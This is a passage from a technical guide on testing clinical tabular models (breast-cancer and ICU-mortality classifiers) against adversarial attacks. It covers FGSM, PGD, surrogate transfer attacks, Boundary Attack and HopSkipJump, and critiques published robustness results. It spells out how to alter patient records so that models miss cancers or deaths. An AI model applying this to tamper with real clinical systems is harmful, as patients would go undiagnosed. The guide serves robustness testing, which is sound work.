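The loss rises by about $\varepsilon\sum_j|g_j|$. Even a feature that barely affects the loss moves by the full ε, because leaving it unchanged would not let the others move further, so the attack changes almost every feature in a record. Changing a feature's units never changes the sign of its gradient, so units affect only how far the attack moves the feature.

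### The steps for one patient

1. Convert the record to the units in which the model takes its inputs.
2. Run the model and compute the loss using the patient's true label.
3. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each feature, keeping the model's weights fixed.
4. Replace each derivative by +1, −1 or 0 according to its sign, and put 0 for age, sex and any other feature that must not change.
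5. Multiply by ε, or by each feature's own limit, and add the result to the record.
6. Convert back to clinical units, clip to the valid ranges and round to charted precision.
7. Run the model on the new record and note the risk and the class.

Step 3 can fail silently when the model is very confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, which most neural network software uses by default, a probability rounds to exactly 1 when its log-odds exceed about 17. The loss for a positive case is then exactly 0, and so is its gradient. The attack leaves the record unchanged, and the tester counts the model as robust for that patient. Taking the gradient of the log-odds instead of the loss avoids this. The failure is a simple case of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because it has no useful gradient, even though the model misclassifies nearby inputs.

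Running the attack with ε = 0 is a quick check on the rest of the code. The accuracy should match the clean accuracy exactly. If it doesn't, something other than the attack is altering the records.

### Logistic regression

For logistic regression, the attack finds the worst change in the budget, as Scholten (2026) notes in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. The model computes the log-odds $z = w\cdot x + b$ and converts them to a risk. The derivative of its loss is

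$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j} = (p-y)\,w_j$$

For a positive case, $p-y$ is negative, so the attack moves each feature against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers $z$ by $\varepsilon|w_j|$, and together they lower it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a negative case, the attack raises $z$ by the same amount. This shift equals the L∞ limit given earlier, so no other allowed change can move $z$ further.

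With a threshold of 0.5, the model changes its answer when $z$ crosses 0. The smallest budget that brings a correctly classified patient to the threshold is therefore

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}$$

Take a model with two features, $w = (2,-1)$ and $b = 0$, and a positive patient at $x = (1, 0.5)$. The log-odds are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, for a risk of 0.82. The absolute weights sum to 3, so the patient reaches the threshold at ε = 1.5/3 = 0.5. The attack lowers the first feature and raises the second:

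| ε | Attacked record | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 1.1) | −0.3 | 0.43 |

If each feature has its own limit $\varepsilon_j$, the denominator becomes $\sum_j \varepsilon_j|w_j|$, and the result is the fraction of the full budget that the attack needs. In the three-feature biopsy model from the beginning, with limits of 30 for area, 0.5 for texture and 0.002 for smoothness, the denominator is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. The patient's log-odds were 0.4, so changing each feature by 80% of its limit brings her to the threshold. A tester can calculate this for every patient in a spreadsheet, without running an attack.

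The derivative also shows that the patient's measurements don't affect the direction of the attack. The factor $p-y$ always has the same sign within a class, so every positive patient receives the same change, $-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, and every negative patient receives its opposite. In the two-feature model, the attack lowers the first feature and raises the second for every positive patient. An attacker can work this out once and then apply it by hand to any chart. Even a thousand attacked patients therefore test the model in only one direction and its reverse. The fixed change also reveals the true label, which matters for defenses that train on attacked records.

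### How AUROC falls below one half

The attack lowers the log-odds of every positive case by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ and raises those of every negative case by the same amount. A positive case with original log-odds $z^+$ still outranks a negative one with $z^-$ only if the gap between them was more than twice that shift:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}} = P\bigl(z^+ - z^- > 2\varepsilon\|w\|_1\bigr)$$

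(A tie counts as half.) On unchanged records, ε is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary AUROC. Once $2\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ exceeds the median gap, the AUROC is below 0.5, and once it exceeds the largest gap, the AUROC is 0. Suppose the two-feature model has two positive patients with log-odds of 1.5 and 2.5 and two negative ones with −1.0 and −0.5:

| ε | Positive log-odds | Negative log-odds | AUROC | Robust accuracy |
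|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5, 2.5 | −1.0, −0.5 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.75, 1.75 | −0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 1.3 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.55 | −0.15, 0.85 | 0.65, 1.15 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.6 | −0.3, 0.7 | 0.8, 1.3 | 0.00 | 25% |

At ε = 0.25, the model misclassifies one of the four patients but still ranks them perfectly. At ε = 0.6, it ranks them exactly backwards but still classifies one correctly.

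An AUROC near 0 results from the attack's use of the true labels and doesn't mean that the model learned the opposite of the truth. The test assumes an attacker who knows each patient's outcome and wants to hide every cancer and raise a false alarm for every healthy patient. Few real attackers would want both. If the attacker only hides positive cases, the required gap is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, half as large. An AUROC drop from a standard gradient-sign test is thus a worst case for the ranking, and a tester with a particular attacker in mind should attack only the records that this attacker would change.

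### Curved models and repeated steps

In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so one long step in the initial direction can fail where a shorter one would succeed. For example, suppose a model predicts death from body temperature alone, with log-odds of $2(t-37)^2 - 1$, where $t$ is in °C, so both fever and hypothermia raise the predicted risk. A patient who died had a temperature of 38 °C, so the model gives log-odds of 1 and correctly predicts death. The gradient is positive at 38 °C, so the attack lowers the temperature. With a budget of 1 °C, it lowers the temperature to 37 °C, where the log-odds are −1 and the model wrongly predicts survival. With a budget of 2 °C, it lowers the temperature to 36 °C, where the log-odds are 1 again and the prediction is correct.

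The basic iterative method (BIM) avoids this overshoot by taking many short steps and recalculating the gradient before each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \text{Clip}\Bigl(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)},y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $t$ counts the steps, and Clip moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. With steps of 0.5 °C and the 2 °C budget, the temperature falls to 37.5 °C and then to 37 °C. The gradient there is zero, so the attack stops, and the model still misses the death.

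When a survivor's temperature is exactly 37 °C, the gradient is zero, so neither FGSM nor BIM changes the record, although a move of 0.8 °C either way would produce a false alarm. PGD takes the same kind of steps but starts from a random point inside the budget. At any starting temperature other than 37 °C, the gradient points away from 37 °C. PGD normally repeats the search from several random starts and keeps the altered record with the highest loss.

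Scholten's thesis gives a good example of how misleading a single-step attack can be. It tests TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained once on a huge number of artificial tables. TabPFN needs no further training for a new dataset, because it reads the labeled patients and the new patient together and predicts the missing label. On artificial datasets with five features, Scholten compared it with two ordinary neural networks, one of which had been hardened by training on attacked records. At larger budgets, FGSM succeeded least often against TabPFN. Under PGD, TabPFN was clearly the most vulnerable of the three up to about ε = 0.7. The order of the models reversed between the two attacks, although the exact rates are rough because the test sets had only 25 records each.

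PGD with five steps from each of five starts needs 25 gradients, and in Scholten's timing experiments it took about 16.5 times as long as FGSM. The extra time is still trivial for a small clinical network, so there is little reason to use only FGSM.

PGD's steps must add up to 2ε for a feature to reach the harmful edge of the budget from a random start at the opposite edge. Scholten's steps of 2ε/T, where T is the number of steps, add up to exactly that. *TabAttackBench* used ten steps of ε/10, which total only ε. On a logistic regression, a feature that started on the side away from the harmful edge would then stop short of it. The average feature would end at three-quarters of ε, so PGD would move the log-odds only about 75% as far as one FGSM step. This may explain why, for logistic regression on three of the benchmark's eight numerical datasets, PGD needed a larger budget than FGSM before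 its success rate leveled off. Logistic regression is a useful test of the attack code because PGD cannot beat FGSM on a linear model and should match it when well configured.

Another warning sign is a success rate that falls as ε grows. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so it cannot make the model harder to attack. He et al. saw such a fall when they ran BIM on WDBC against FT-Transformer, a neural network that adapts the architecture of language models to tables. The success rate fell from about 35% to almost 0 at the largest ε, so a tester who tried only that budget would have judged the model almost perfectly robust. Cutting the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the steps to 20 removed the drop. They give the original step size as ε/10 in their set-up but as 0.2 in their discussion, so it is unclear which step size caused the failure.

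### Attacking trees through a surrogate

All of these attacks would leave a tree model's inputs unchanged, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tester can attack a surrogate instead and see whether the altered records also fool the trees:

1. Run the tree model on a set of records and save its predictions.
2. Train a logistic regression or a small neural network to reproduce them. An attacker who can't query the trees has to train it on true diagnoses instead.
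3. Run the gradient-sign attack on the surrogate.
4. Feed the altered records to the trees and count the errors.

The attack transfers if the trees make the same errors as the surrogate. If it doesn't transfer, the trees may be robust, or the surrogate's gradient may have pointed in the wrong direction.

The second cause is a real risk in WDBC because features such as radius and area rise and fall together. For example, a tree might classify a tumor as malignant when its area is above average. A surrogate with log-odds of 3 × radius − 1 × area, both in standard deviations from the mean, would give the same prediction as the tree for almost every real patient. For a malignant tumor with both values at 1, the surrogate's log-odds are 2. An attack with ε = 0.6 lowers the radius to 0.4 and raises the area to 1.6. The surrogate's log-odds fall to −0.4, so it predicts benign. But the tree still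 predicts malignant because it uses only the area, which has moved further into the malignant range.

The surrogate must agree with the tree model on most clean records, but that agreement isn't enough to make the attack a good test of the trees. A tester should report the agreement rate, the attack's success on the surrogate itself, and its success on the trees. It also helps to take a sample of patients, change one feature at a time by ε, and check how often the tree model's risk estimate moves in the direction the surrogate predicted. If the attack flips most of the surrogate's predictions but few of the trees', and the directions often disagree, the result provides little evidence about how robust the trees are. A stronger test uses several different surrogates and counts a patient as vulnerable if an attack built on any of them flips the tree model's prediction.

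Scholten's results on WDBC show how much a surrogate can reveal. TabPFN has gradients, so Scholten could attack it directly with PGD, but he also attacked it with records built against a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), another model that separates the classes with a plane. There were 142 test biopsies. The thesis standardizes its artificial data and refers back to the same processing for WDBC, so ε is presumably in standard deviations. Multiplying its transfer rates by the number of successful attacks gives these counts:

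| ε | Errors by logistic regression, direct attack | Errors by SVM, direct attack | Errors by TabPFN, direct attack | Errors by TabPFN, records built on logistic regression | Errors by TabPFN, records built on SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 94 | 101 | 24 | 91 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 122 | 128 | 42 | 117 | 120 |
| 1 | 133 | 134 | 56 | 129 | 129 |

TabPFN seems far more robust than the two linear models under direct attack, but it is almost as vulnerable as they are to the transferred records. The last two columns may include a few errors that TabPFN made before any attack, but the effect is small because it misclassified only three of the 142 clean records. Scholten concludes that the direct attacks failed because TabPFN's gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial inputs, and that their low success rate is not evidence of robustness. Adding random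 starts improved the direct attack more than adding steps did, but even the strongest version succeeded less often than the attacks transferred from the surrogates.

Transfer is less reliable on other data. In single-step attacks on Spambase, a collection of emails, at least 96% of the records that fooled a linear model also fooled TabPFN. On Ionosphere, a set of radar signals, only 31% to 46% transferred at ε = 0.25, and 82% to 85% at ε = 1. The thesis also describes a benchmark by Djilani and colleagues in which TabPFN and a similar model served as surrogates for XGBoost and random forests. They sometimes outperformed the usual surrogates, but results varied greatly between datasets and random seeds. Passing a test with one surrogate and one seed is therefore weak evidence that a tree model is robust.

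A transfer rate should also be reported with its denominator, the number of cases in which the attack fooled the original model. On Haberman's Survival, a dataset of breast cancer surgery patients, the logistic regression attack at ε = 0.25 had a transfer rate of 100%, but it had fooled the logistic regression on only one patient.

### Reading published results on breast cancer data

In two 2025 articles, Brohi and Mastoi used FGSM to attack neural networks, each trained on 14 of the 30 WDBC features. *AI Under Attack* set ε to 0.1, and accuracy on 114 test biopsies fell from 97.4% to 61.4%. *From Accuracy to Vulnerability* set ε to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 98% to 53%. Taken at face value, the attack with one-tenth the ε reduced accuracy more.

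The units may explain part of this. *From Accuracy to Vulnerability* scales each feature to the range 0 to 1, so its budget is 1% of the range, or about 24 units of mean area. *AI Under Attack* reports scaling its data to between 0 and 1 with scikit-learn's StandardScaler, but that tool produces standard-deviation units, which have no fixed range. Its ε = 0.1 allowed a change of 236 in mean area if it meant a tenth of the range, but only 35 if it meant a tenth of a standard deviation. In the second case, the two articles' budgets were not very different.

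The errors in *AI Under Attack* are stranger than their number. The article also tests random noise with a variance of 0.05, which it calls an evasion attack:

| Test | Benign, correct | Benign, called malignant | Malignant, missed | Malignant, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 70 | 2 | 1 | 41 |
| FGSM | 28 | 44 | 0 | 42 |
| Random noise | 29 | 43 | 0 | 42 |

FGSM should make malignant tumors look more benign and benign tumors look more malignant. Here the model detected every malignant tumor under attack, including the one it had originally missed. Random noise, which has no preferred direction, produced almost the same results. The most likely explanation is a fault that affected both tests, such as a difference in scaling between the original and altered records that made nearly every tumor look more malignant. If so, the fall to 61.4% was mostly due to that fault, not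 the attack. A run with ε = 0, which leaves the records unperturbed, would have shown whether this was the cause.

Brohi and Mastoi define their summary score, the Post-Attack Vulnerability Index, as the loss of accuracy divided by the original accuracy. That formula gives 36.9% for FGSM, but they report 38.6%, which is the error rate after the attack. Their other two scores are also error rates after the attack.

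The fall to 53% in *From Accuracy to Vulnerability* is also hard to interpret. The attack's budget for mean area is about 0.07 standard deviations. Scholten's logistic regression was attacked with a budget of 0.25 standard deviations, more than three times as large, and still classified 69% of the test biopsies correctly. A neural network can be much more sensitive than a logistic regression, so the result isn't impossible. But the article attacked a "slightly customized" version of the network it had tuned, and it reports one representative run at one ε. Results at several budgets would show whether accuracy declined smoothly from 98%, as it should in a working test, or dropped to about 50% as soon as the attack code ran. Brohi and Mastoi list such a test as future work in *AI Under Attack*.

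*TabAttackBench* uses a range of budgets and a clearly stated scale. On 114 WDBC test records, clean accuracy was 93.9% for logistic regression, 97.4% for an ordinary neural network, 90.4% for TabTransformer and 97.4% for FT-Transformer. All four models showed the plateau in FGSM's success rate at ε = 0.3 mentioned earlier. However, the next smaller budget was 0.1, so the models could have differed at budgets in between. For mean area, that range is 0.7 to 2 standard deviations.

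The models may also be unusual. He and colleagues trained all of them for 20 passes through the data in batches of 512 records, but the WDBC training set has only 398, so each pass was a single update and each model received only 20. A hospital would train a model for much longer, which could make its weights, and therefore its vulnerability, quite different.

The benchmark's comparison of attacks contains an error involving the attack budget. In the preprint, He and colleagues report that PGD's changes to WDBC records had an average L2 length of 2.11 against FT-Transformer, compared with 0.34 for BIM, and they attribute the difference to PGD's search method. They give both attacks' budget as 0.3, but moving all 30 features by 0.3 gives a length of only $0.3\sqrt{30} = 1.64$, so an average of 2.11 is impossible at that budget. An appendix lists the budgets at which each attack leveled off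 on this model as 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM, and both lengths are possible at those values. PGD's changes were probably longer because its budget was ten times as large.

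## Running a decision-boundary attack

The success of a gradient-sign attack on a tree model depends on how closely the surrogate matches that model. A decision-boundary attack needs no surrogate because it uses only the predicted class. The tester submits many altered versions of a record, notes whether the model classifies each as benign or malignant, and uses the results to search for the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

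A decision-boundary attack suits tree models because their risk scores are flat between cutoffs. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked XGBoost models that detect cyberattacks. One of their methods, ZOO, changes one feature at a time by a small amount and estimates a gradient from the change in the score. On data about phishing websites, XGBoost classified 98.1% of unaltered records correctly. Under ZOO, its accuracy averaged 98.0% over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, and raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not lower it. Under HopSkipJump, which uses only predicted classes, accuracy averaged 65.3%. ZOO missed errors close to the records because the flat scores gave it no gradient to follow.

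The attack also suits closed hospital software. A commercial alarm may show staff only "alert" or "no alert", but anyone who can enter a record and read the screen has the access needed to run the attack.

An attack that uses only predicted classes also gets around gradient masking, which some defenses cause. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a neural network in a way that pushes its probabilities to 0 or 1. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found that FGSM failed completely on two distilled image classifiers, while their label-only attack still worked. The changes it made were typically about 8% larger than on the undefended network for handwritten digits and about 50% larger for small photographs. Distillation may have helped a little on the photographs, but far less than FGSM's failure suggested.

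### The Boundary Attack

The method that Brendel and colleagues introduced, the Boundary Attack, starts with a large change that already works and gradually makes it smaller. For one patient, the steps are:

1. Start from a record that the model puts in the other class, such as a real patient with the opposite prediction.
2. Take a small step in a random direction, then adjust the new point so that it is exactly as far from the patient as the old one.
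3. Ask the model for the class. If it has gone back to the patient's original class, discard the step and draw another.
4. Otherwise, move a little toward the patient and ask again. Keep the new point only if it is still in the wrong class.
5. Adjust the step sizes. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps stay in the wrong class, shorten them. If about half or more do, lengthen them. Adjust the inward steps by their own success rate in the same way.
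6. Stop when the inward steps have shrunk almost to zero.

The target in step 5 is one half because a flat boundary through the current point divides the random directions equally. A much lower share means that the boundary curves noticeably within one step.

In the two-feature model from the gradient-sign attack, with log-odds of $2x_1 - x_2$, the positive patient is at (1, 0.5). The attack can start from a negative patient at (0, 2), which is 1.80 away, and should end at (0.4, 0.8), the boundary point closest to the positive patient, at an L2 distance of $1.5/\sqrt5 \approx 0.67$. This boundary is straight, so it has only one closest point, but the search can get stuck in several places on a curved boundary. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image, it ended at two different solutions of similar size. A tester should therefore use several starting records and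 keep the shortest change.

The attack finds small changes but needs many queries. On ResNet-50, a large image classifier, its median squared change was less than half that of the Carlini–Wagner attack and a third larger than DeepFool's. It used about 1.2 million predictions per image, compared with about 44 passes through the network for DeepFool, counting both predictions and gradients.

### HopSkipJump

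The Boundary Attack wastes most of what it learns. A rejected step shows on which side of the boundary a point lies, but the attack discards that information. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use it to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round has three parts:

1. Search the line between the patient and the current misclassified record by repeated halving, ending just on the wrong side of the boundary.
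2. Test $B$ random points a short distance from there. Write $u_b$ for the direction of each point and $\phi_b$ for its result, +1 if the model gives the wrong class and −1 if it gives the original one. With $\bar\phi$ as the average result, the estimated direction is

$$v = \sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar\phi)\,u_b$$

3. Move along $v$, deeper into the wrong class. The first step length to try is the current distance from the patient divided by $\sqrt t$ in round $t$, and the attack halves it until the new point is in the wrong class.

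The sum works because points in the wrong class pull $v$ toward their side of the boundary, and points in the original class push it in the same direction. Subtracting $\bar\phi$ reduces the error when the current point isn't exactly on the boundary.

In the two-feature model, the log-odds fall evenly from 1.5 at the patient to −2 at (0, 2). They reach 0 at 43% of the way (1.5/3.5), a distance of 0.77 from the patient. If the attack estimates the boundary's direction perfectly, the next round reduces the distance to 0.69 and the following round to 0.68, close to the true distance of 0.67.

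Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on image classifiers. These are the median L2 distances for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs with 3,072 values each:

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The HopSkipJump tests used at most 25,000 queries per image, and on the much larger ImageNet pictures the attack was still improving at that limit. Label-only attacks on images have continued to improve, and *ADBA* (2024) reports clearly better results on ImageNet than four earlier ones. Attacking a clinical record should take fewer queries because it has far fewer values than an image, but the number of test points per round still matters. By a rough calculation for a flat boundary, using 100 points gives an estimated direction about 18° off the true one with eight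 features and 34° off with 30 features.

Rajhans and Khawarev used only 20 points in each of eight rounds. Chen and colleagues start with 100 and increase the number every round, for a total of about 1,600 over eight rounds. The next table compares the small HopSkipJump search with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that worsen the model's score. The accuracies are for XGBoost, again averaged over budgets up to 0.3 standard deviations.

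| Dataset | Features | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ToN-IoT (network traffic) | 10 | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 43 | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| Phishing | 48 | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 83 | 89.4% | 43.8% |

HopSkipJump came close to Square Attack only on the data with ten features. Rajhans and Khawarev think that more features make the boundary harder to search with so few queries. The same flat-boundary calculation supports this, since 20 points give a direction about 40° off with ten features but 68° off with 83. The datasets also differ in other ways, and HopSkipJump ran on 120 records against 300 for Square Attack, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, a tester who had run only this version of HopSkipJump on the encrypted traffic would have thought the model fairly robust. Testers who can see risk scores should also run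 an attack that uses them.

### The straight-line boundary walk

Eniolade's audit uses a much simpler test, which takes 50 correctly classified test patients and moves each one toward the nearest example of the other class in steps of 0.05. The test stops moving a patient when the predicted class changes or after 100 steps, and the model's score is the average number of steps divided by 100. Eniolade acknowledges that this is not the full Boundary Attack and that it measures distance along a fixed line, not the shortest distance to the boundary.

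In the two-feature model, a walk toward (0, 2) crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.77, which is 15% more than the true distance of 0.67. The distance along a single direction can overestimate the true distance but never underestimate it, because the true distance is the shortest in any direction. With a flat boundary, the error depends on the angle between the walk and the shortest route. Here the angle is 30°, and 0.67 divided by the cosine of 30° is 0.77.

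Longer steps can add to the overestimate. The class changes on the 16th step, at 0.80, when each step is 0.05, but on the second, at 1.0, when each step is 0.5. Long steps can also jump over a narrow region of the other class, especially with tree-based models.

The result also depends on which other patients are in the data. If there were a negative patient at (0.3, 0.9), the walk would go toward that patient instead and cross the boundary at a distance of 0.67, almost exactly the true distance. The model would seem less robust even though it had not changed.

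Units can have a much larger effect. Suppose the hospital switches the second feature from centimeters to millimeters, so its values are ten times larger and its weight in the model is ten times smaller. Every prediction stays the same, and the line from the patient to the same target crosses the boundary at the same record. But that crossing is now 6.4 units away and would take 129 steps of 0.05. The walk stops after 100 steps, so the patient gets the highest possible robustness score, although the boundary is only 0.75 units away by the shortest route.

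The step size may be why all three WDBC models in the audit have boundary scores close to 1. If the step of 0.05 is in the features' raw units, 100 steps cover a distance of 5, while the standard deviation of mean area is 352. Most walks would then stop well short of the boundary, however robust the model was. For the ICU features, 100 steps cover 5 standard deviations, which should be enough to reach most targets.

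When a walk reaches its limit, the tester knows only that the class was the same at every tested point on one line. The boundary could be very close in another direction or just beyond the last step. The model could also misclassify the target patient, in which case the line may not cross the boundary at all.

Standardizing the features and choosing a target that the model assigns to the other class would remove some of these problems. Repeated halving also takes fewer queries than fixed steps, since ten queries locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length. With tree models, the line may cross the boundary several times, so it is safer to test about 20 evenly spaced points first and then repeatedly halve the first interval where the predicted class changes. This is close to the first part of HopSkipJump, so the tester might as well run the whole attack.

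### Categories, thresholds and flat regions

A search that moves between two patients in small steps produces fractional values for categories, such as a sex of 0.05. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues adapted the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO to deal with this problem. They attacked 82 of the 1,000 loan applications in the German Credit data, all of which an XGBoost model had correctly rejected as risky.

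With the original software, all three attacks had a success rate of 0%. The software counted a risk score below 0.5 as a success and stopped there, but the model rejected any application with a score above 0.192. After Cartella and colleagues changed the threshold to 0.192, all three attacks succeeded every time. The same mistake would be easy to make with an ICU model, because deaths are uncommon and a hospital may set its alarm well below 0.5.

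Unrealistic values still made up 47.6% of the successful records from the Boundary Attack and 87.0% of those from HopSkipJump. Cartella and colleagues corrected each candidate record during the search by rounding whole-number features, replacing negative values with zero where necessary, and choosing exactly one option for each category. They also restored fields that an applicant could not change, such as age and credit history. The success rate remained 100% with these corrections.

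That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump begin with a record that already has the wrong class, so they can hardly fail without a limit on distance. The size of the change is more informative. Cartella and colleagues counted changes to fields that a loan officer would probably check. Penalizing these changes in the distance measure reduced them from about seven per application to fewer than three for the Boundary Attack, but only from about seven to six for HopSkipJump.

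The starting record should have the patient's own age and sex. Copying these into another patient's record may change that record's predicted class, so the tester has to check the class again before running the attack.

Another difficulty with trees is that HopSkipJump's convergence proof assumes a smooth boundary, while a tree's boundary consists of flat walls, each perpendicular to one feature's axis. The estimated direction is good near the middle of a wall, but near a corner the test points mix information from several walls, and the attack may get stuck. If the model assigns every test point the same class, each $\phi_b - \bar\phi$ is zero and the estimate gives no direction. The tester then needs to spread the points more widely or move closer to the boundary before estimating again.

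Rounding can cause the same failure by turning different test points into identical records. The standard test distance in HopSkipJump is the current distance divided by the number of features. For an ICU patient one standard deviation from the current record, this changes each of the eight features by about 0.04 standard deviations. With the spread assumed earlier, the change in temperature is 0.03 °C, which usually disappears when the chart rounds to tenths of a degree. Saving every answer avoids repeating identical queries, but it doesn't supply the information that distinct test points would have provided.

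How long the queries take depends on access to the model. A tester with the model file can run thousands in seconds. Someone who has to type each record into hospital software, at ten seconds per record, would need almost three hours for 1,000 queries and 139 days for 1.2 million. Chen and colleagues point out that online services can limit the number of requests and flag long runs of similar ones. A hospital could also watch for such runs.

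### *Boundary on the Table*

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent label-only attack for tabular data. The attack makes random changes of increasing size until the predicted class changes, finds the boundary by binary search, and then moves features back toward their original values one at a time for as long as the prediction stays wrong. The last step makes sense for tree models, because many of the changed features may have had no effect on the prediction.

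The attack succeeded on at least 95% of records for every combination of model and dataset. The models were logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, the boosted-tree models XGBoost and CatBoost, TabPFN and two versions of the language model RoBERTa. The five datasets cover credit card approvals, forest types, survival on the *Titanic*, a balance scale and tic-tac-toe, and none is clinical.

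Kazoom and colleagues describe the attack as needing few queries, but they report iterations (at most ten, with a step size of 0.1), and one iteration can take several queries. The attack also chooses features with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP calls the model many times and normally uses the model's risk scores, which an attacker who sees only labels would not have. For these reasons, the reported totals can't be compared with HopSkipJump's.

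The iteration counts are also odd. On the credit card and forest data, attacks on seven of the eight models averaged exactly 10 iterations, the maximum, so every record must have taken all ten. Yet over 95% of the attacks succeeded, so the count may not show when the class first changed.

It is also unclear how many of the changes were feasible. The method resets each value to its permitted range or category, which should prevent fractional categories, but the results tables don't report the size of the changes or the share of plausible records. On two datasets, some of the "errors" may be correct answers. The weights and their distances from the center determine the label in the balance-scale data, so changing a weight can change the correct label. Replacing an X with an O on a tic-tac-toe board can likewise change who has won. The high success rates show that the models' answers are easy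 to change, but they are weak evidence that small, realistic edits would cause a clinical model to make errors.

### What to record

The results of a decision-boundary attack should include:

- **Distance:** the median over patients, measured on the final records after rounding and feasibility checks. It needs a norm and a unit, such as "L2, in standard deviations". The patient in the two-feature model is 0.67 from the boundary in L2 but only 0.5 in L∞, so an L2 distance is not comparable with a gradient-sign budget.
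- **Queries:** the total per patient, including the search for a starting record, and the median distance at several points, such as 500, 1,000 and 5,000 queries. If the distance is still falling at the end, a longer search would probably make the model look less robust.
- **Failures:** the number of patients for whom the attack found no feasible record in the other class, and the number of walks that reached their step limit.

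Failed walks should be included in the median as distances larger than any the attack measured. Suppose three walks give distances of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, and two others fail at a limit of 5. The median is 1.1. Dropping the failures would lower it to 0.7, and counting them as 5 and taking the mean would give 2.44. If the tester doubled the limit and the same two walks still failed, the mean would rise to 4.44 but the median would stay at 1.1.

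## What attacks on ICU and health-record models have found

Results on the WiDS data are the best comparison for a new ICU model, because three studies have attacked models trained on these data with the same method and budget. The data cover 91,713 ICU patients, about 9% of whom died, with 186 features per patient. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy trained five neural networks to predict which patients would die. They then altered the records of patients who had died, trying to make the networks predict survival.

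The attack, CAA for short, begins with Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), which takes ten gradient steps to raise

$$\text{loss}(x,y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x)$$

where each penalty measures how badly the record breaks one rule about its features. If a rule said that diastolic pressure can't exceed systolic, the penalty would be max(0, diastolic − systolic), so 105/80 would cost nothing and 83/95 would cost 12. The steps start at 2ε, and the attack halves them when they stop making progress.

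CAA runs a genetic algorithm called MOEVA on the records of patients whose prediction CAPGD can't change. MOEVA combines and mutates altered records over 100 generations, favoring those that lower the score of the true class, stay close to the original and break few rules. It needs no gradient, so it also works on tree-based models. A final record that breaks a rule or exceeds the budget counts as a failed attack.

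The attack can change a record by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. *TabularBench*, a benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy that builds on this attack, includes example code that scales each numeric feature to the range 0 to 1. If the WiDS attack measures distance on that scale, it can move one feature by half its range, 25 features by a tenth of their ranges, or all 186 by 3.7%. A heart rate that runs from 30 to 180 in the data could change by 75 beats/min. Changing a 0/1 column would require a distance of 1, so the attack could not change sex or any other category.

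### Nine models under the same attack

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, repeated the attack on the five networks and added a random forest, XGBoost, TabPFN v2 and TabICL. TabICL works like TabPFN, and each used up to 10,000 labeled patient records as context.

All three studies report "robust accuracy", but they attack only the records of patients who died, so the figure is recall, the percentage of deaths that the model predicts.

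| Model | Deaths predicted, original records | After CAPGD | After CAA | Share of predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 77.6% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 82% |
| RLN | 77.5% | 62.1% | 60.9% | 79% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% | 70% |
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 47.5% | 46.0% | 61% |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 7.9% | 5.5% | 7% |
| XGBoost | 80.4% | – | 35.7% | 44% |
| Random forest | 49.3% | – | 11.0% | 22% |
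| TabPFN v2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% | 44% |
| TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 40% |

CAPGD can't attack trees, so the CAA results for trees come from the genetic search alone. For the five networks, the CAA results are within 0.2 percentage points of those Simonetto and colleagues originally reported.

Performance on unchanged records was a poor predictor of performance under attack. TabNet predicted more deaths than any other network before the attack and almost none after it. XGBoost had the highest recall of all nine models, but of every 1,000 patients who died, it flagged 804 before the attack and 357 afterwards. The random forest's 11.0% partly reflects its threshold, since it missed half of the deaths even before the attack. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed deaths and false alarms, the random forest was the best of the nine before the attack.

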